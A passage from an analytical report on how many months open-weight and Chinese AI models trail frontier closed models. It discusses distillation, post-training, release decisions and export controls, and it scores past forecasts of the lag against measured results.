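Distillation can save a lot of computation on a single test. Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers reached a given score on GPQA Diamond with several times less initial training, and on the competition problems in MATH with orders of magnitude less. Epoch AI warns against generalizing from this because the saving differs so much between the two tests.

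Evidence on broader ability is weaker. The open-weight model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

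Epoch AI tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can make training several times as efficient, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. This gain is about as large as the factor that remains unexplained for Kimi K2.5 after allowing for training aimed at tests. The match gives some support to distillation as the explanation, but not much, because copied methods and wasteful training by the leaders could also account for the factor.

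If distillation makes a follower three times as efficient, the formula above gives a saving of one year when general efficiency grows threefold a year, and about four months when it grows 31-fold a year. Both figures probably overstate the effect of a ban, because a follower cut off from Claude could still distil open-weight models, including its own, and could spend more on reinforcement learning.

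People who follow the field closely disagree about how much Chinese companies' advances depend on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic says the advances depend on these abilities "in significant part." It has a stake in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies and supports export controls, which would look less effective if those companies had caught up through their own ingenuity. Just Security also rejects the view that engineering alone explains China's efficiency.

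Lambert wrote in February that distillation probably accounts for a large part of open models' ability to keep up, but that it matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* said distillation had contributed relatively little to that model, if at all. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is far from the whole explanation, and attributes much of the improvement to the model's greater size.

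The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weak scores in cyber security and mathematics may be a sign of distillation. They could equally mean that Moonshot did less reinforcement learning in those areas. Researchers have also looked for similar wording in different models' outputs, and one such analysis suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But Epoch AI mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's, so it is unclear how far to trust this kind of evidence.

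The dates give slight evidence of which models could have benefited. The campaign that OpenAI described began at most about two weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, so it can hardly have contributed much to that model. Any benefit would more likely appear in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. The Claude exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came early enough that they could have helped with Kimi K3.

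Distillation can also start quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A follower can start learning from a model's answers before it understands how the model works.

Overall, distillation probably shortens the lag by a few months. Shortening it by a year would require both a large efficiency gain and slow progress elsewhere. An effect near zero is hard to reconcile with the effort several companies reportedly put into distillation.

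### Post-training on a fixed base model

A developer doesn't need a new base model for every release. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3* that "every gain comes from post-training". The two announcements were 59 days apart.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (automating tasks) | 26.2% | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 59.9% | 73.0% | 74.7% |
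| ExploitGym, flaws exploited in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| GDPval-AA (professional work), rating | 1,508 | 1,769 | 1,743 |

Z.ai reported these results itself, except for the GDPval-AA ratings, which come from Artificial Analysis. The improvement was especially large on tasks where the model has to act, such as automation and exploiting flaws, and smaller on an exam that draws more on knowledge. This would be expected if post-training mostly improves how well a model uses the knowledge it already has.

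Two months is less than the three months that Epoch AI allows for a new training run, and the developer also avoids much of the cost. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning was similarly quick and cheap. If reinforcement learning can teach the missing ability, a follower with a strong base model can therefore catch up much faster than you would expect from its total computing power.

This has limits. As with R1, the base model has to be strong enough to succeed occasionally. The leaders can also post-train their own models, with more computation and better training environments. And some of GLM-5.3's gains may be narrower than they appear in the table, as its cyber results indicated.

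Publishing a strong model also lets other developers build on it. GLM-5.3's download page lists three further-trained versions and 37 compressed ones, which need less memory. A developer even less cautious than Z.ai would need to pay only for the last stage of training.

### Decisions to release or withhold

According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Qwen2-72B matched it 15 months after the release, so the lag from the end of training was about 22 months. SemiAnalysis assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026. If so, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about six months after training ended and 4.2 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

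Rivals have nothing to copy while a model is secret, and a long period of testing before the announcement gives the laboratory a head start that the usual figures don't include. After the announcement, withholding the model mainly prevents distillation.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it, and there is little sign that this slowed rivals down. GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on ExploitBench about as quickly as GLM-5.2 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's cyber tests, even though Anthropic sold access to Opus 4.6 from the start. But Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 in June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, so rivals may have had a similar model to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation from a Fable or Mythos-class model. A single case can't show how long rivals would have taken if Anthropic had withheld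 Fable 5 too.

Commercial pressure makes long delays expensive. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the loss. SemiAnalysis puts the delay between the assumed end of Mythos's training and Fable's release at 114 days, or 16 weeks. At the paper's average rate of decline, a model delayed that long would start with about a third of the share it could have had. The loss would be smaller among companies with long contracts, which OpenRouter's data don't cover.

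OpenAI and Anthropic have also been releasing models more often. SemiAnalysis counts a new release every 51 days on average since coding agents took off, compared with every 213 days in the period up to GPT-4o. Each release gives followers a newer model to learn from.

The followers' decisions matter just as much for the open-weight lag. Meta and Alibaba now keep their best models closed, while Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after the success of DeepSeek-R1. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag could grow by months without any change in what Chinese companies can build.

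### What could lengthen the delay

The gap in spending between leaders and followers could widen. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the top American laboratories to have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips, while export controls still held Chinese companies back. By the formula above, doubling the ratio of the leaders' computing power to the followers' adds about 7.6 months to the lag if efficiency grows threefold a year, and about 2.4 months if it grows 31-fold. Followers have so far caught up faster than the formula predicts, so the true effect may be smaller.

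The leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI described this benefit as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. It would favour whoever has the strongest model and the most chips to run it on. A laboratory that kept such a model to itself would also deny rivals its outputs, and outsiders might not know that the frontier had advanced.

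Hiding a model's reasoning makes each of its answers less useful for training. This didn't prevent the quick replication of o1, but followers still seem to want the full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and the larger Alibaba operation reportedly had the same aim. If laboratories get better at protecting reasoning, followers will have to generate more of their training data themselves, which takes more computation.

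Stricter checks on accounts could have a similar effect, but they're hard to enforce. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

China could also lengthen the delay outside its borders. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Under these rules, foreigners could still use a new Chinese model online as soon as its developer offered it, but might have to wait longer to download the weights. The added wait would depend on how quickly officials grant licences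 and whether they refuse any for models with strong cyber abilities.

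## How accurate past predictions of the delay were

Predictions made before 2025 tended to overestimate how long followers would take, by eight months or more in the two clearest cases. Most estimates since then have been within about three months of the measured lag. Predictions that open models would overtake closed ones have been wrong so far. Assuming that the lag would stay at its last measured value gave poor predictions until 2025, but has since been about as accurate as the forecasts.

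In the scores below, the error is the predicted lag minus the measured lag. A positive error means the forecaster expected followers to take longer than they did. If someone gave a range, the error is the distance from the measured lag to the nearer end of the range. Several well-known statements are estimates of the lag at the time rather than forecasts, but they can be scored the same way.

### Predictions about who would lead

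In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, posted an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023) reports that the memo spread quickly among staff. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and summarized its argument as being that open-source AI would outcompete both companies. They had verified that the memo was genuine but disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they asked.

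Sernau set no date, so the error in his prediction can't be measured in months. It had not come true by August 2026, because closed models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had set every record on the ECI since March 2023. He also overrated the open models of the time. He wrote that Google's models had only a slight edge in quality, but Llama 2, released three months later, was still far behind even GPT-3.5 Turbo in SemiAnalysis's comparison.

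When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. No Llama model has set a record on the ECI. Meta was well over a year behind the frontier until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, a closed model that was still about two months behind.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, considered a weaker claim. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked about several years in turn, and 126 people made forecasts. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. On January 1, 2025, the newest leading open model was the six-day-old DeepSeek-V3, which was six to ten months behind the frontier, depending on the index. A Yes is therefore compatible with a long delay. Metaculus closed the question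 in October 2025 and annulled the part about 2026.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that in June 2026 Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, predicted that his company would have an open model rivalling Anthropic's closed model Fable before the end of the year. Claude Fable 5 had come out that month, so he was predicting a delay of at most six to seven months.

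Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after only two months. It roughly matched Fable 5 on several tests but exploited only about half as many software flaws on ExploitGym. Tang's prediction therefore came true four and a half months early for some kinds of work, but GLM-5.3 didn't fulfil it for cyber. Tang didn't say which version of Fable he meant, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by October.

| Who and when | Prediction | What would count as true | What happened | Error |
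|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau, April 2023 | Open-source AI will outcompete Google and OpenAI | An open model sets the record on the ECI | None had by August 2026 | No date given |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Llama will be the most advanced from 2025 | A Llama model sets the record | None has | Wrong |
| Metaculus question, October 2023 | A frontier open model on January 1, 2025 | Metaculus's ruling | Yes | Not measured in months |
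| Tang, June 2026 | A Z.ai model rivals Fable by the end of 2026 | An open Z.ai model about level with Fable 5 | GLM-5.3 was, on some tests, in August | 4.5 months early on those tests, open for cyber |

A prediction that the same three companies would stay in front would have been more accurate than Sernau's or Zuckerberg's. Both correctly expected open developers to improve quickly, but the leaders kept improving too, so open developers who caught up with GPT-4 were still behind the frontier.

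### When an open model would match GPT-4

In 2022 Cottier used the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B as his main measure of how long replication takes. He expected future leading models to be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3, mainly because of the cost of computing. If that meant they would take at least as long, no open model should have matched GPT-4 before February 2025. Qwen2-72B matched it on the ECI in June 2024, about eight months earlier.

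He was right about the cost. Training Qwen2-72B took roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-3, and Llama 3.1 405B took more than 100 times as much. But by then more developers could pay for training, and some published their weights, so a model could spread faster even though it was more expensive to replicate.

Cottier also made two forecasts in the Rethink Priorities study about how open the leading developers would be. He was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models, and 65% confident that Google would open-source fewer of its best ones. Both look correct. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or o1's training recipe, and Google has kept its main Gemini models closed, though it publishes the smaller Gemma models. This added secrecy evidently didn't make the delay as long as it was in the GPT-3 era.

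Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) opened that September, two months after Llama 2 was released. It asked whether a model as capable as the original GPT-4 would be available to download before 2025, and it resolved Yes. The 107 forecasters ended at 99%, but that figure shows little foresight because Llama 3.1 405B had come out five months before the deadline. Judging how well they predicted the outcome would require their odds from 2023. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* set its deadline at the start of 2027, which turned out to be far too late to test forecasters' accuracy.

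Manifold, where people bet play money, had a market that is more informative because it divided the future into periods. At one point, Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* gave these odds for an open model that matched or beat GPT-4:

| Period | Probability | Open model released in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 1.2% | Mixtral 8x7B, roughly level with GPT-3.5 |
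| First half of 2024 | 2% | Qwen2-72B, above GPT-4 on the ECI |
| Second half of 2024 | 88% | Llama 3.1 405B, the first that observers widely treated as GPT-4's equal |
| 2025 | 6% | – |
| 2026 | 1% | – |

Traders did very well if the answer is Llama 3.1 405B and very badly if it is Qwen2-72B. The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, gives a penalty of

$$-\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.13 for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen, although the two models came out only 46 days apart. The market required a model to match GPT-4 on at least three fairly standard, general tests. This fits Llama better than a statistical index that didn't exist yet.

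Traders on related Manifold markets gave a 12% chance that there would be an open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024, and an 83% chance by the end of 2024. These odds probably date from the first half of 2024, about a year after GPT-4 came out, so the traders had much more evidence than Cottier had in 2022.

### Estimates of the lag in months

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China. Epoch AI's figures put the Chinese lag that month at 14 months, its longest since 2023, so even Schmidt's lower figure was ten months too long. By the end of the year he was saying that China had caught up remarkably fast.

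Epoch AI's November 2024 prediction was more accurate. Its study put open models about a year behind closed ones and expected the lag to shorten in 2025, largely because of Meta's plans for Llama. The lag did shorten, but because of DeepSeek. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, and Kimi K2.5 matched o3 after 9.4 months. However, the second lag is 13.2 months if counted from o3's announcement instead of its release, so one could argue that Epoch AI was wrong.

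Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He was arguing for export controls, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's progress, but his estimate was good. V3 lagged by 6.2 months on the ECI, about seven on SemiAnalysis's tests and 9.8 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Two months later Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, gave a shorter estimate. He told Reuters that he used to think China was six to nine months behind in everything, but now thought it was probably three months behind in some core technologies (The Kathmandu Post, 2025). He thought China was ahead in areas such as infrastructure software.

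The best comparison for Lee's estimate is R1, then China's best-known model. On competition mathematics, R1 roughly matched the full o1, which OpenAI had released 3.6 months before the interview. On METR's time horizons, it had passed only o1-preview, which was 6.4 months old by then. Lee's estimate was therefore about right for mathematics but too optimistic for longer tasks.

AI 2027, a detailed fictional account of how AI might develop, was published in April 2025. It puts China's leading company about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026. CAISI measured the same lag for GLM-5.2 that June, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI in July. The forecast was impressively close for one made more than a year ahead. But its comparison may include the leader's unreleased models, which the measured lags exclude.

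In February 2026 Lambert expected open models to lag by six to nine months overall. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the same range in June for America's lead over China. That range fits CAISI's estimates of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, but is a little longer than the lag measured by the ECI.

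In the title of his June post, Dborin predicted that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026, the date when his trend line for the lag on the Artificial Analysis index reached zero. On that day, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier, so the trend line underestimated the lag by about three months.

The headline was partly a joke, and Dborin gave reasons to doubt it. On the index's coding component, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had risen moderately. His average over 18 tests stayed at just under five months, which was nearly two months too long by Raschka's measure. A straight line would also soon predict that open models are ahead, but copying can only bring a follower close to the frontier, not past it.

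| Who and when | Predicted or estimated lag | What it is scored against | Measured lag | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier, 2022 | At least 23 months, on one reading | First open model above GPT-4 on the ECI | 15 months | +8 |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | 24 to 36 months | Chinese lag on the ECI that month | 14 months | +10 |
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Less than 12 months in 2025 | Open models matching o1-preview and o3 | 4.3 and 9.4 months | 0 |
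| Amodei, January 2025 | 7 to 10 months | DeepSeek-V3 on three indexes | 6.2 to 9.8 months | 0 to +0.8 |
| Lee, March 2025 | 3 months in some areas | Age of the o1 model that R1 had matched | 3.6 or 6.4 months | −0.6 or −3.4 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 6 months in mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) and Kimi K3 (ECI) | 4.4 to 6 months | 0 to +1.6 |
| Lambert, February 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Epoch AI's averages and CAISI's estimates for early 2026 | 4 to 8 months | 0 to +2 |
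| Sacks, June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) and Kimi K3 (ECI) | 4.4 to 6 months | 0 to +1.6 |
| Dborin's line, June 2026 | 0 on December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3.1 months | −3.1 |
| Dborin's 18-test average, June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3.1 months | about +2 |

The two large errors are both positive and predate R1. Since then the errors have been small, with no clear direction. The people who were too optimistic about followers had mostly just seen a follower do well. Lee was speaking two months after R1, and Dborin's line ended with a run of strong releases. In a similar but smaller case, one of the researchers behind *How far behind are open models?* commented that he would have expected V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than it had.

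It is too early to judge some recent forecasts. Ahmed warned only days ago, in November 2026, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Lambert predicted in April that open models would struggle as the frontier moves to specialized work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are more private than code. GLM-5.3 is rated slightly above Fable 5 for professional work, which is early evidence against Lambert's prediction. But he also expected followers to keep up on any popular test they could build a training environment for, so one good rating doesn't refute him.

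### The simple rule

The rule requires no knowledge of AI. When a laboratory shows something new, the predicted time to replicate it is however long the most recent completed replication took. The table shows the rule applied to open-weight models, with all figures in months.

| Frontier model | Last completed lag at the time | Actual lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 6 (GPT-2) | 33 | −27 |
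| GPT-4, March 2023 | 33 (GPT-3) | 15 | +18 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 15 (GPT-4) | 4 | +11 |
| o3, April 2025 | 4 (o1-preview) | 9 | −5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 (o1-preview) | 8 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4 (o1-preview) | 8 | −4 |

The rule was nearly useless for the first three models. Cottier's figure of 23 months predicted the delay for GPT-4 much better than the 33 months to LLaMA did. The rule would also have given 23 months if OPT-175B counted as a replication of GPT-3. Epoch AI's November 2024 prediction was also more accurate than the rule, which would have kept the lag at about a year.

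For the last three models, the rule's errors are smaller but all negative, because R1 had been unusually quick. A careful forecaster could have noticed this when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. By then o3 had been available for seven months and no open model had matched it, so the lag behind o3 was already certain to exceed four months. The average of the lags for GPT-4 and o1-preview, just under ten months, would have been within two months of the actual lag for all three models. But such a formula is easy to find afterwards, and three overlapping cases don't show that it will keep working.

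The rule predicts average lags over many days better than it predicts the lags of single models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag on the ECI at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated it at four months for early 2026, so the rule was off by one month. Under the paper's stricter definition of catching up, the average was six months and the rule was off by three.

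The rule of assuming no change in the delay has a mixed record against individual forecasters since 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the delay at 3.4 months in June 2026, based on GLM-5.2. Assuming no change from then would have come within about ten days of Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and been more accurate than both of Dborin's predictions. The match with Raschka's figure is partly luck, because the two sources use different methods. AI 2027 did about as well as the rule. It predicted a delay of six months for mid-2026, while the rule would have predicted 4.3 months in April 2025, based on R1. The rule's prediction is almost exactly right by the ECI but 1.7 months too short by CAISI's tests. AI 2027's prediction is right by CAISI's tests but 1.6 months too long by the ECI.

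Claude Mythos Preview was a harder test, because its cyber ability was well above the previous trend. Anthropic predicted in April 2026 that the ability would spread. Extending the old trend from that point suggests open-weight developers would have needed about a year to match it. Applying the rule with the 5.7-month delay that Lyptus Research had already measured for cyber tasks gives late September.

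GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in mid-August, after 4.2 months. The delay predicted by the rule was 1.5 months too long, and the one predicted by the trend was about eight months too long. This suggests that when the leading developers improve suddenly, followers may do so too, instead of continuing at their old pace. But GLM-5.3 was still behind at complete attacks, so the rule's predicted date may have been too early for those.

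Tang's deadline for matching Fable was also close to the rule, at slightly longer than the six months CAISI measured for GLM-5.2. The rule's recent success is to be expected if the lag has been roughly stable since early 2025. However, the rule cannot predict a change in the lag, such as the one R1 brought or the one Ahmed expects.

### Why the scores are uncertain

Many predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Chinese models might be only a matter of months behind. Any lag from two months to more than a year would fit that description. Lee's phrase "some core technologies" is almost as vague.

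Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, but he gave no year. Part of what worried him has already happened. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. But that doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos 5, and few people have a computer that can run such a model.

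Prediction markets force people to be more precise, but their questions can still be ambiguous. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* used the improved GPT-4 of November 2023 as the model to beat and required a win on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be specified later. Traders also argued about whether Llama 3.1 405B counted as open source. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* used a single test, AlpacaEval, but traders still had to ask which version of GPT-4 it referred to and whether GPT-4o counted. A high AlpacaEval score is also weak evidence of reasoning ability, since R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on it although the two were almost equal at competition mathematics.

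Even a precise prediction can be right on one benchmark and wrong on another. Evaluators put V4 Pro anywhere from two to eight months behind, so some measurement could support any prediction in that range. In June 2026 Sacks said the United States was six to nine months ahead, while Axios reported that Stanford's AI Index suggested Chinese models had largely erased the American lead. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests. By that measure, Lambert and Sacks were right or slightly too low, and AI 2027 was at least two months too low. The small positive errors in the table may therefore come from scoring predictions mostly against public tests.

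Famous forecasts are also a poor sample of what informed people expected. People still cite Sernau's memo because it was striking. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting piece of writing about language models he had seen in a while. A 2023 forecast that open models would stay about a year behind would have been closer to the truth but would have attracted less attention. Forecasts that came true are easier to find later because the people who made them repeat them. The ten scored estimates, two of them from the same post, are too few to rank anyone's skill.

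Several forecasters also had something to gain. Zuckerberg and Tang were promoting their own models, Lee runs a Chinese AI company, and Amodei wanted tighter export controls. Amodei's estimate was still among the best, so forecasts from people with an interest in the answer are worth checking rather than discarding.

A forecast that anyone could score would name the closed model, the test, the evaluator, the type of access and the date. For example, someone could predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview's 80% on PortBench in CAISI's own runs. The best open-weight score CAISI had reported by June 2026 was V4 Pro's 44%, so even a rough date would give a good idea of how far behind the forecaster thinks open models are on unfamiliar programming work.
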